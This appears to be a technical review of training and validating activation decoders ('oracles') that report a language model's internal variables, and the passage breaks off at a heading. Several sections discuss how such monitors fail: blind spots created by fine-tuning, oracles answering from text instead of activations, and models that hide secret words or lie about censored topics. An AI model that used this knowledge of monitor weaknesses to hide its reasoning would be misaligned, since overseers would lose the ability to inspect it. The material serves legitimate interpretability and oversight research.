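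Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report finding, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to output that word. The directions most active at a given moment form a word-linked subspace, which they call a workspace. It accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations, but swapping concepts within it has large effects on the model's output. A monitor could list the active words, but the list would be the same for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".

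Dawlah and colleagues wrote sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse, varying which person was the agent, which was the patient (the one acted on), and which was mentioned first. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of the sentence to tell whether a given person was the agent. The word-linked part of each activation consisted of the 16 word directions that best fit it, and the control was a random 16-dimensional subspace.

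| What the probe receives | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the word-linked part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Word-linked part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The first person mentioned is the agent in an active sentence and the patient in a passive one, so a linear probe can't compute the role from separate representations of word order and grammatical voice. Similarly, in Othello, it can't compute a disc's colour from separate representations of the disc's owner and whose turn it is. The high scores in the first row therefore suggest that the model has already combined word order and voice.

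However, those scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28% for the full residual stream, so the probe usually got the roles backwards. At the person's own word, it was between 59% and 64%, while the word-linked part stayed at 51% or 52%. A decoder trained on doctors and nurses could easily fail on drivers and passengers. The label program should produce many pairs, include each sentence with its roles reversed, and hold out whole pairs for testing.

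Dawlah and colleagues then tried to change the roles by shifting activations along a direction that separates agent from patient. In the two Gemma models, this changed how readily the model named a person as the agent. But it affected the difference between a sentence and its role-reversed version no more than shifting along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The shift seems to have made the model favour one name regardless of the sentence's content. This is weak evidence because a check on the editing method failed in all three models. Swapping one person's word direction for another's should have changed the answer, but it moved the answer's probability by less than half a percentage point.

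The last test removed the ten most active word directions at a person's word and measured how much the model's preference for the right agent fell. The loss specific to binding is this drop minus the loss on a simpler task, recalling which person matched a professional cue. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, and the loss specific to binding was 27.5% of the original preference, compared with 0.6% after removing random directions. Two other versions of the word directions gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence instead had no effect.

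Qwen3.6-27B lost almost nothing in the same test. Dawlah and colleagues also count Gemma-3-12B as undamaged, but its result looks inconclusive. Its loss at the person's word was 27.3%, almost the same as in the larger Gemma, while random directions caused a loss of 10.1%. Dawlah and colleagues set the result aside because the two tasks weren't equally hard for this model and its recall also suffered. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of that training from that of size.

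A probe still couldn't read the roles from the word directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, so the damage there doesn't mean that those directions hold the roles. The model may need to represent which people are present before it can assign them roles, and may store the roles elsewhere. A decoder meant to report who did what to whom should therefore receive the full residual stream.

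## Training the decoder on verified labels

A verified label consists of a value, a layer and a token position, such as b=7 at layer 18 on the `4` of `a=3, b=a+4`. A probe can train on this label directly, but a language decoder needs it phrased as a question and answer, and the choice of questions affects what the decoder learns.

### Turning a label into questions

The label program can write the questions from templates. In this table, the activation comes from the last token of the text shown, and b has passed its tests at the `4`.

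| Text so far | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `a=3, b=a+4` | What is b? | 7 |
| `a=3, b=a+4` | Is b equal to 7? | Yes |
| `a=3, b=a+4` | Is b equal to 9? | No |
| `a=3, b=a+4` | b is 9, isn't it? | No, b is 7 |
| `a=3, b=a+4` | What is d? | There is no d |
| `a=3, b=a+` | What is b? | Not yet determined |

The last two rows train the decoder not to guess. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty. The label "not yet determined" is certainly correct before the `4`. Sites where b failed its tests are less useful for this training because the model may still represent b there in a form the tests missed. The program should therefore leave those sites out instead of labelling them "not represented".

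If every "not yet determined" example comes from a `+`, the decoder can learn to give that answer whenever it recognises a `+`. Prompts that continue with `c=b+2` contain a second `+`, and b has a value by then. If b passes its tests there too, `+` appears in training with both answers.

The program shouldn't generate the question "What is twice b?" for the activations at the `4`. The model hasn't reached the doubling yet, so the decoder would have to double b itself, and training would reward it for calculating the answer instead of reading it from the activations.

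Yes/no questions need careful sampling. Suppose a and the added number each run from 1 to 9, half the suggested values are correct, and the program picks the wrong ones evenly from 2 to 18. Since 10 is the most common sum, the answer to "Is b equal to 10?" is yes two thirds of the time, compared with one sixth for "Is b equal to 2?" A decoder that ignores the activation could score 62% by answering from the question alone.

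Taking the wrong value from another prompt is better, alternating between prompts that share a and prompts that share the added number. For 3+4, the wrong value could be 9 from 3+6, or 6 from 2+4. A decoder that ignores the activation then scores 50%, and one that recovers a single operand scores only 59%.

Scoring an oracle only on its one-word answers can miss useful information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when they ranked its answers by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

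### Injecting the activation

The oracle of Karvonen and colleagues receives a prompt such as `Layer 18: ? What is b?`, where the first question mark is a placeholder for one activation. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder i, the code then changes the oracle's residual stream to

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, vᵢ is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Dividing vᵢ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ makes it as long as hᵢ. If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 200, the code shrinks vᵢ to a twentieth of its length before adding it to hᵢ. One oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers, which may differ greatly in length.

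LatentQA replaced the decoder's vector with the activation instead of adding the two. Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer but switched to addition because the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The formula discards the length of vᵢ. This probably matters little for a whole activation, but it could ruin an attempt to keep the operands out by injecting only the part that carries b. Suppose distributed alignment search finds b along a single direction u. The vectors for b=7 and b=8 would be 7u and 8u, which differ only in length, so the oracle would receive identical inputs. To avoid this, the researcher would have to inject the whole activation or scale every vector by the same constant.

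The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Ordinary fine-tuning then adjusts a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) to make the written answer more likely. For Qwen3-8B, training on about a million examples took roughly ten hours on one H100 chip.

### Layers and positions

Karvonen and colleagues took their training activations equally from three layers, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth, which are layers 9, 18 and 27 in Qwen3-8B. If b has passed its tests only at layers 16 to 22, using all three layers would give two thirds of the examples an unverified label. The label program should therefore sample only from the layers where b passed.

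Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results at layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model. Supplying layers 21 to 25 together worked even better. They also found that hallucinations fell roughly in line with the number of positions supplied.

Extra positions are riskier for a task variable. A window covering `a=3, b=a+4` supplies the activations at both operands, which makes it easier for the decoder to do the addition itself. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar concern about their yes/no questions, because the oracle could answer many of them by text inversion if it received the whole sequence. They used a single activation for two thirds of those examples. For b, it makes sense to start with the single activation at the verified site and add other positions only if b passes verification there too.

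Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle generalized poorly when they always took the activation from the same position near the end of the text, so they chose randomly among the last few positions. The program can vary the position of b by adding unrelated equations before it, but the researcher then has to repeat the tests on the new prompts.

### How partly computed variables become label noise

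The invented tally of 200 swaps can be scaled up to 10,000 training examples. The swaps worked more reliably for single-digit sums than for larger ones. If a failed swap means that the model isn't using b, the labels divide as follows:

| Training prompts | Examples | Model uses b | Label has no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sums | 10,000 | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| Single-digit sums only | 5,500 | 5,200 | 300 |

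Restricting the data to single-digit sums removes 45% of the examples but 86% of the unsupported labels, and the program can easily generate more examples.

These 2,200 unsupported labels are all correct sums, so training on them rewards a decoder for adding the operands or guessing common values, and more data of the same kind would make it better at both. Random labels would do less harm, because random errors follow no pattern and a decoder trained on enough data can largely ignore them.

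The same tests can filter individual prompts. The researcher can use each training prompt as the base for five swaps and keep it only if, say, at least four give the predicted answer. A few prompts will still pass by luck. The filter takes five extra runs of the target model per prompt. Like any filter, it also changes the guessing baselines.

### What else goes into the training

There is little reason to use a language model as the decoder if it will be trained only on questions about b. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a set of narrow tasks about models' written reasoning, and the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know only b, because it takes far less compute to train. An oracle is worth the extra compute if training on known variables helps it answer questions for which nobody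 has trained a probe.

The best evidence for that kind of transfer comes from broad training. Karvonen and colleagues used this mix:

| Training data | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby words | 600,000 | The text before or after the activation |
| Yes/no questions | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets, on topics such as sentiment and verb tense |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |

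The full mix did better than the smaller ones in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Most of the tests differed greatly from the training data.

Adding a dataset also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues compared mixes of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. The mix with all three kinds of data scored higher on most measures than the mix without word prediction, even though 60% of its examples were word prediction, which left far fewer direct questions and answers. Training on all one million examples improved the results further. Variety and quantity both seem to help, but the comparison tested the effect of adding only one kind of data, on one model.

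Bauer and colleagues improved this recipe while keeping training fixed at 50 million tokens. Their benchmark score adjusts for chance, so 0 means guessing. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with their own questions about the target model's reasoning raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Separately, replacing the web text in the word-prediction task with text the target model had written raised it to 0.274. The full recipe, which also used several layers and doubled the injection strength, reached 0.435.

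Bauer and colleagues attribute the gain from new questions partly to solvability, meaning that the activations plausibly contain the answer. Another language model judged solvability when it wrote the questions. Intervening on a task variable could test solvability much more directly, but they did not do this.

None of these recipes mainly uses verified task variables as labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes another recipe, which trains a decoder to reconstruct the input text from an activation and then to answer questions about that text. Its labels are true of the text, but nobody has checked that the target model uses the information.

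We therefore don't know whether verification would improve a general decoder. A fair test would train three oracles on the same number of examples. The first would use an existing training mix. The other two would replace a tenth of that mix with questions about task variables, one with verified labels and the other with unverified labels from the same program. If verification helps, the oracle trained on verified labels should do best on tasks outside its training data. The mix should probably stay broad throughout training, because when Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on one task after another, it forgot the earlier ones. They advise taking at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

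Task variables could help in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Bauer and colleagues tried such a stage, and some scores rose while others fell. They say the main obstacle was getting a judge model to tell good answers from bad ones. The program can grade answers without a judge model, and it can also check whether the decoder's answer changes from 7 to 9 when the activation comes from `a=3, b=a+6`.

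### Fine-tuning that creates blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words. They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy, and another on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, using the same training questions for every oracle.

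The table shows how often the oracles recovered the secret word from models that had trained only on Taboo and gave hints willingly.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even when one model had both secrets. When the models were trained to refuse to discuss their word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

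The oracle still represented the missing word internally. Linear probes on the oracle's own activations could identify the word far more often than chance, although they might just have recognised which model supplied the activations. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 gave stronger evidence, because it made the oracle more likely to name the word.

Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle learned to suppress the word when turning its activations into an answer. According to their appendix, they injected activations at the oracle's layer 18, much later than in the original recipe. The layers they identified would then be the first to process the injected activations, so the problem may lie in how the oracle takes them in. Injecting at this layer may also have made the effect stronger than under the original recipe.

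The likely cause is that the trace of "leaf" was present throughout the training activations but the answers never depended on it, so the oracle could do better in training by ignoring it. This wouldn't happen to b in the same way, since b varies and the questions are about it. But it could happen to anything that stays the same across the task. For example, if every prompt requires doubling b, a decoder may become unable to report that the model is doubling.

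The program should therefore vary the operation as well as the numbers, and generate questions about both. It is also safer to take the training activations from the original model and apply the trained decoder to fine-tuned versions, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The evidence comes from five words and one base model, and nobody tested whether a few training questions about the secret word would have prevented the problem.

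### A chess model trained on computed answers

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used program-generated answers on a much larger scale. They connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to Leela, a 240-million-parameter chess network. For each position, Leela computes a vector for each of the 64 squares at every layer. New connecting layers let the language model use these vectors as it writes. The first phase of training changed only the connecting layers and the vectors for some new chess tokens.

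This phase had four stages:

| Stage | Example question | Share of new questions | Accuracy on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 100% | 99.97% |
| Current moves | Which pieces can give check? | 90% | 98.97% |
| Future board | After the bishop moves to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 86% | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After the pawn moves to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 80% | 96.07% |

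The remaining questions in each stage came from earlier stages, to prevent forgetting. The positions came from human games. A program generated and checked every answer, and each answer included a version that software could grade. Each type of question had three formats. For the future stages, each question listed one to eight moves, and the program computed the resulting board.

Leela receives the current board as input, so the board is not a hidden variable here. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to work out the board from a list of moves. Answering questions about Leela's board shows that the connecting layers can extract information that Leela was given.

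The future boards have a different problem, because the moves appear only in the question, which Leela never receives. Leela's activations may represent some likely future moves, but they can't specify which sequence the question will list. The language model and the connecting layers must therefore work out at least part of the new board themselves. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted this ability, because a good explanation has to follow the consequences of a move. But the same ability is a concern for an activation decoder, because this system reached 96% on questions that no activation could have answered alone.

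The question stages seemed to prepare the model for writing explanations. After a first round of training on written explanations, the first move it suggested avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 1.3% without the question stages. But skipping those stages also left the connecting layers almost untrained, so this doesn't show that computed answers are better than other training data.

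GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first set of explanations, and Bhaskar and colleagues removed those that recommended illegal or poor moves. In each of the seven rounds that followed, the model analysed the positions after three candidate moves, another language model combined these analyses into one explanation, and the chess engine Stockfish helped filter the results. The best explanations became new training data.

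Stockfish can check whether a move is good, but not whether an explanation describes anything in Leela's activations. When at least five moves were almost equally good, the finished model chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so its explanations are best understood as describing the position rather than Leela's activations. Its answers about the board were nearly perfect, but a judge model rated its use of chess concepts in explanations at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

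### Labels from experiments on the model

A researcher can also intervene on the target model and use the result as the label, instead of computing an answer from the task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced activations from "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of" at a chosen token and block of layers. They trained another model to predict whether the target's output would change and what it would become. In a second experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the trained model had to predict how removing the hint would affect the target's answer.

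With Qwen3-8B as the target, these are the shares of predictions that were exactly right:

| Model making the prediction | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what activates particular directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The labels came from an automated procedure and were noisier. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, especially on whole activations. They conclude that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it.

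*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a smaller advantage for starting from a copy of the target model. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder based on Llama itself scored 0.286 for overlap with the correct answers, and one based on Qwen3-4B scored 0.274. The questions were about the input text, so answering them may require less information about how the target model works. For task variables, starting from a copy of the target still seems safer.

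The swaps that verify b already produce experimental labels of this kind, because the researcher records the model's output after each swap. All 200 pairs in the invented tally can be used to train the decoder to predict that output, including the 44 where the label program's prediction was wrong.

An experimental label is true of the model even when the model doesn't compute the task the way the program does. It is less specific than a verified label, because a swap that moved the operands can produce the same answer as one that moved b. A decoder needs the verified label to learn that the activation carried b=8, and it can use the experimental label to learn what effect that had.

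A decoder can also learn to predict experimental labels without reading activations. In the test with hints, the trained model received the question and the hint as text, but no activations from the target. A copy of Qwen3-8B could make many correct predictions just by computing its own answer to the question without the hint.

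## Checking that the decoder reads activations rather than text

A decoder trained on a verified label may still not read b from the activations. It can answer "b is 7" by text inversion (rebuilding the prompt and doing the sum), by guessing from the question, or by using facts from its own training.

The table shows how three decoders would answer "What is b?" The guessing decoder always picks 10, the most common sum.

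| Activation supplied | Decoder that reads b | Decoder that rebuilds the text and adds | Decoder that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From `a=3, b=a+4` | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| From `a=5, b=a+4` | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| From `a=3, b=a+4`, after an edit that changes b to 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| From `a=3, b=a+4`, if the model has miscalculated b as 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

A researcher can detect a decoder that guesses by changing the prompt. Detecting one that does the addition itself requires a case where the text implies one value and the activation holds another.

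### Removing the activations

The easiest check is to ask every test question without injecting an activation. If the decoder still beats the guessing baseline, it is getting some answers from the questions or its own knowledge.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran into this problem when they tested the released Qwen3 oracles on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3-32B knows facts about the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong that it refuses to discuss or lies about. An oracle could in theory reveal what the model is hiding, but it started as a copy of Qwen3 and knows the same facts. On these two topics, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship. In a workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they recommend making this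 check standard.

A decoder can't do well on the Taboo task by reading text alone. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on models that each had one of 20 secret words. Without activations, an oracle's input is the same for every word, so it can't be right more than 5% of the time. With activations, the oracles named the word 22% to 43% of the time. The word never appears in the target model's text, so the oracles can't have found it by text inversion.

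A decoder may do badly on empty placeholders simply because they are an unfamiliar input. A fairer test injects an activation from a randomly chosen prompt instead. Training a second decoder on the same questions without activations is better still, because that decoder can learn to guess the answers from the text.

### Giving another model the text

A text-only baseline puts the same questions to a model that has the input text but no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on questions that earlier research had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. By privileged information they mean information that is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. They tested a decoder trained on LatentQA and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation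 into a model without training it to read activations. These are the average scores on six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A good score on these questions therefore isn't evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at layer 15 and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this method also averaged 64%. With a single activation, the best version averaged about 31%, which is a reason to give a decoder as few positions as possible. For b, though, a decoder has to recover only two digits, so one activation might be enough.

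This two-step method is also a useful baseline for task variables, because it measures how well text inversion alone performs. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, built a stronger version to reduce hallucinations. Their first model reconstructs the text without receiving the question, and a second model answers from the reconstruction, so a person can inspect what the first model recovered. They trained the first model to preserve the meaning, names and numbers of the original text. The system beat the best earlier decoder by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. Those questions were about the input text, so the gains reflect better text inversion. An oracle that can't beat such a system on b may be doing only text inversion.

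Li and colleagues also created a test whose answers couldn't be inferred from the text. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented attributes such as favourite food and sport, then asked decoders about these people. The target model had learned the facts, but both decoding methods scored 0% on all six attributes.

In another version, Li and colleagues used real foods and sports but shuffled them among the people, which removed the usual links between names and attributes. The decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. They also taught the invented facts to the decoder instead of the target model. The LatentQA decoder still got 12% to 45% right, depending on the attribute, so it was probably reporting some of its own knowledge. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, because each attribute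 had at most ten possible values.

These results don't apply to every decoder. Karvonen and colleagues found that their more broadly trained oracles could recover biographical facts that were absent from the input text and that only a fine-tuned target model had learned.

Bauer and colleagues tried a harder baseline, a model trained on the same objective as their oracle but given all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. The baseline starts as a copy of the target model, so it can compute similar activations itself. If it matched the oracle on every task, the oracle would add nothing to monitoring but could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains.

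A competent text-only model will always answer 7 on the running prompt, so no decoder can beat it. The baseline can only show that accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't distinguish a decoder that reads the sum from the activations from one that adds the numbers itself.

### Changing the activations but not the tokens

In a swap test, the question stays the same and the activation comes from another prompt. An arithmetic test by Jakkli and colleagues illustrates failure. Qwen3-32B had to answer problems immediately, and the oracle was asked to predict the model's answer from activations either on the prompt or on only the formatting tokens just before the answer. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

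The correct number may have been high on the oracle's list of candidates, a possibility that Jakkli and colleagues mention but didn't test rigorously. The failure also counts against the oracle only if the target model had computed the answer at those positions, which an intervention would have to establish.

In the number-prediction test in Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, an oracle predicts the numbers involved in an equation from activations on that equation. If those numbers are written there, the oracle can pass by recovering the text, which is easier than finding an answer that the model hasn't written.

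A stricter swap keeps the supplied tokens the same. In `a=3, b=a+4` and `a=5, b=a+4`, the activation comes from the `4`, but b is 7 in the first and 9 in the second. A decoder that recovers only the `4` can't tell them apart. Passing this test still doesn't rule out text inversion, because the activation may also carry the earlier digit.

Jakkli and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 pairs of word problems. One version of each problem was complete and the other left out something essential, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in solutions to either version. The oracle received the activations on one of these phrases and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information 59%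 of the time when the problem was complete.

This result suggests that the oracle was ignoring the model's state, but the target model's activations might not have contained the fact that the dimensions were missing. When Bauer and colleagues adapted the test, they described it as using questions where the model doesn't recognise the gap. If the target model didn't detect the gap, the label would be true of the problem but not of the model. With a verified variable, by contrast, the researcher knows that the two activations differ in b.

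On their own benchmark's test with identical tokens, Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement from their new training recipe.

### Making the text and the activation disagree

Editing b is the most direct way to separate a decoder that reads the value from one that adds. The swaps from the verification stage supply the edits:

1. Take a swap at the `4` that replaced only the part of the activation carrying b and changed the target model's answer from 14 to 16.
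2. Give the edited activation to the decoder and ask for b.
3. Count how often it answers 8, how often it answers 7, and how often it answers something else.

An answer of 7 suggests that the decoder is adding the operands, although it might have read a second copy of b that the edit missed. An answer of 8 is good evidence only if the edit left the operands unchanged, since a decoder that adds would also respond to a change in them. Copying the whole activation would make the test uninformative, because it would copy the operands too.

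Jakkli and colleagues could only edit the text. They studied points in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning where the model wrote "Wait" and changed course, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases where a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then took cases that the oracle had got right and introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, leaving the tokens at the supplied positions unchanged.

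In 15 cases with edited text, every time the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before the positions whose activations it received. For example, when the model was checking that 17×23=391, one edit replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to mention digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before those positions. Editing the activations directly would not have added a keyword to the text.

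One of their other experiments did change the activations directly. They added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to Qwen3-32B's activations, so little that its text barely changed. A language model that had only the text found no difference, but the oracle detected the shift. Text inversion can't easily explain this result, though the experiment tested only one concept, and pushing activations in an unusual direction may be easier to notice than changing 7 to 8.

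Prompts that the target model gets wrong create the same kind of disagreement without an edit. As with probes, the decoder should report the b that the wrong answer implies, and the activation has to come from before the `2`. The researcher should score the decoder separately on these prompts, because a few wrong answers among thousands of correct ones will barely affect its average score.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026) reports an oracle failing this kind of check on competition mathematics. The Qwen3-8B oracle received activations from the words of the problem and wrote out a solution even when the target model had got the problem completely wrong.

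### Signal that accuracy misses

A decoder can also look worse than it is. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% when a model is being sycophantic and 10% when it isn't. It will always answer "No" and get 50% accuracy on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. The AUC measures this separation as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

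Jakkli and colleagues reported near-chance scores, which Bauer and colleagues attribute largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". In their reply, Bauer and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on sycophancy.

The reply is only partly convincing, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC for sycophancy, which was 0.60. But they used ten prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and ten without. If each prompt contributed one score, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.85, which is compatible with either view. A high AUC also doesn't show where the signal comes from. Reasoning that follows a hint may be worded differently, so the AUC needs a text-only baseline as much as accuracy does.

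For b, the researcher can compare the oracle's probabilities for every possible value. Torrielli and colleagues did this with the 20 secret words, scoring each word directly instead of letting the oracle write freely:

| Oracle | Free answer | Best-scoring word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". A similar tendency might explain the repeated "10" and "12" in the arithmetic test. One could test this by measuring whether the oracle gives 7 a higher probability when b=7 than when b=9, even if its top answer is 10 both times.

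The number of positions the decoder reads also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course and had a judge model score the answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 with one activation and 2.10 with 50. It matched a text-only Qwen3-8B at about 20 positions and beat it at 50. Testing a decoder on a single activation may be unfairly hard for open-ended questions like this.

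### Competition mathematics without a label program

The mathematics study shows that these checks are harder when no program supplies the intermediate values. It tested natural language autoencoders, which consist of two trained models. The verbalizer turns one activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards text that makes the reconstruction accurate. Unlike an oracle, the verbalizer is not given a question.

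The study used the openly available autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately. The verbalizer received the activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether each passage indicated the method, the intermediate values, a coherent route to the model's answer and, for wrong answers, the mistake.

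Method and values were graded separately because a passage can contain one without the other. For a problem about how many water bottles 12 scouts and 3 leaders need at three each, Gemma's passage included the intermediate value 15 but no method beyond arithmetic. Its passage on the number of diagonals of an octagon had the general formula and the answer, 20, but no intermediate values. One of the best passages, for a problem about the slope of a line, contained the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

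Such passages were rare. Many listed irrelevant numbers and methods alongside the right ones. For Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only about 3% of passages indicated the mistake even ambiguously, and only two did so fairly clearly.

The verbalizer may have confabulated even the good passages. If it recovers the problem and the model's likely answer, it can invent plausible steps between them. Inventing them is easier when the answer is correct, which might be why the passages with correct answers looked better.

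Reconstruction accuracy would show that the value 14/7 came from the activation if the activation could be rebuilt accurately only from a passage that included it. But the real passages didn't allow better reconstructions than someone could reasonably get by inventing steps from the problem and the answer. In a follow-up check, a single fixed vector was at least as close to the real activation as the reconstruction was for 29 of the 39 problems tested, all of which Qwen2.5 had solved.

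Editing the passages didn't settle the question either. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ+1 and 2ⁿ−1 are both composite. It answered 561, and the passage mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Replacing that mention with the correct condition and shifting Gemma's activation by the resulting difference corrected the answer. This method corrected the answers in 11 of 65 promising cases, but using the shift from a different problem corrected 10, so most of the successes probably came from disturbing the activation.

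The grading was also unreliable. For one problem, the Qwen3 oracle wrote a fluent solution to a different problem that happened to have the same answer, 16, and the graders gave that solution the top mark for coherence.

Labels computed by a program avoid much of this trouble. They make a grader unnecessary, and the program can also generate prompts that have the same answer but different intermediate values. Both `a=3, b=a+4, c=b×2` and `a=1, b=a+1, c=b×7` give c=14, but b is 7 in the first and 2 in the second. A decoder that guesses b from the final answer will give the same value for both. When the researcher edits b, the program can compute what the decoder and the target model should each output.

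### Training the decoder to follow edits

The edits can also be used as training data. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report some of their own internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at a given token. They call it "causal bypass" when a report relies on something correlated with the quantity instead of the quantity itself. A neuron's activation is often predictable from the text, so a model can learn to estimate it that way.

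To check whether the reports relied on the text instead of the activations, the experiment replaced the neuron's value with a random one as the model ran. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched natural values. For neurons in late layers, they matched the replaced values no better than chance, except at tokens near the end of the text. Some reports on early layers matched the replaced values better, with correlations of up to 0.86.

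Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training, with the loss

L = w·L_natural + (1 − w)·L_replaced + β·L_drift

The first two terms measure the error on natural and replaced values, and w sets the balance between them. The last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Training with this loss made the reports follow replaced values much more closely without making them worse on natural ones. The advantage on natural values was largest for text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where a shortcut based on English text would plausibly fail.

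The models in this study reported on themselves, while an activation decoder receives the activation directly, but the same remedy should apply. If some training examples supply the activation for `a=3, b=a+4` with b edited from 7 to 8, and the correct answer is 8, a decoder that just adds the operands will get those examples wrong. The training data also needs unedited examples, because a decoder trained only on edits might learn to detect the edit. The researcher also needs to reserve some kinds of edit for testing, such as edits to another variable or at another layer.

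That last test may be the hardest. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the improvement carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers left out of training. They also tried describing features in plain words to help the models report on new ones. The models could then predict the natural values of unseen features but not the replaced values. A decoder whose answers correctly follow edits to b might likewise fall back on text inversion for c.

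### Confidence and agreement

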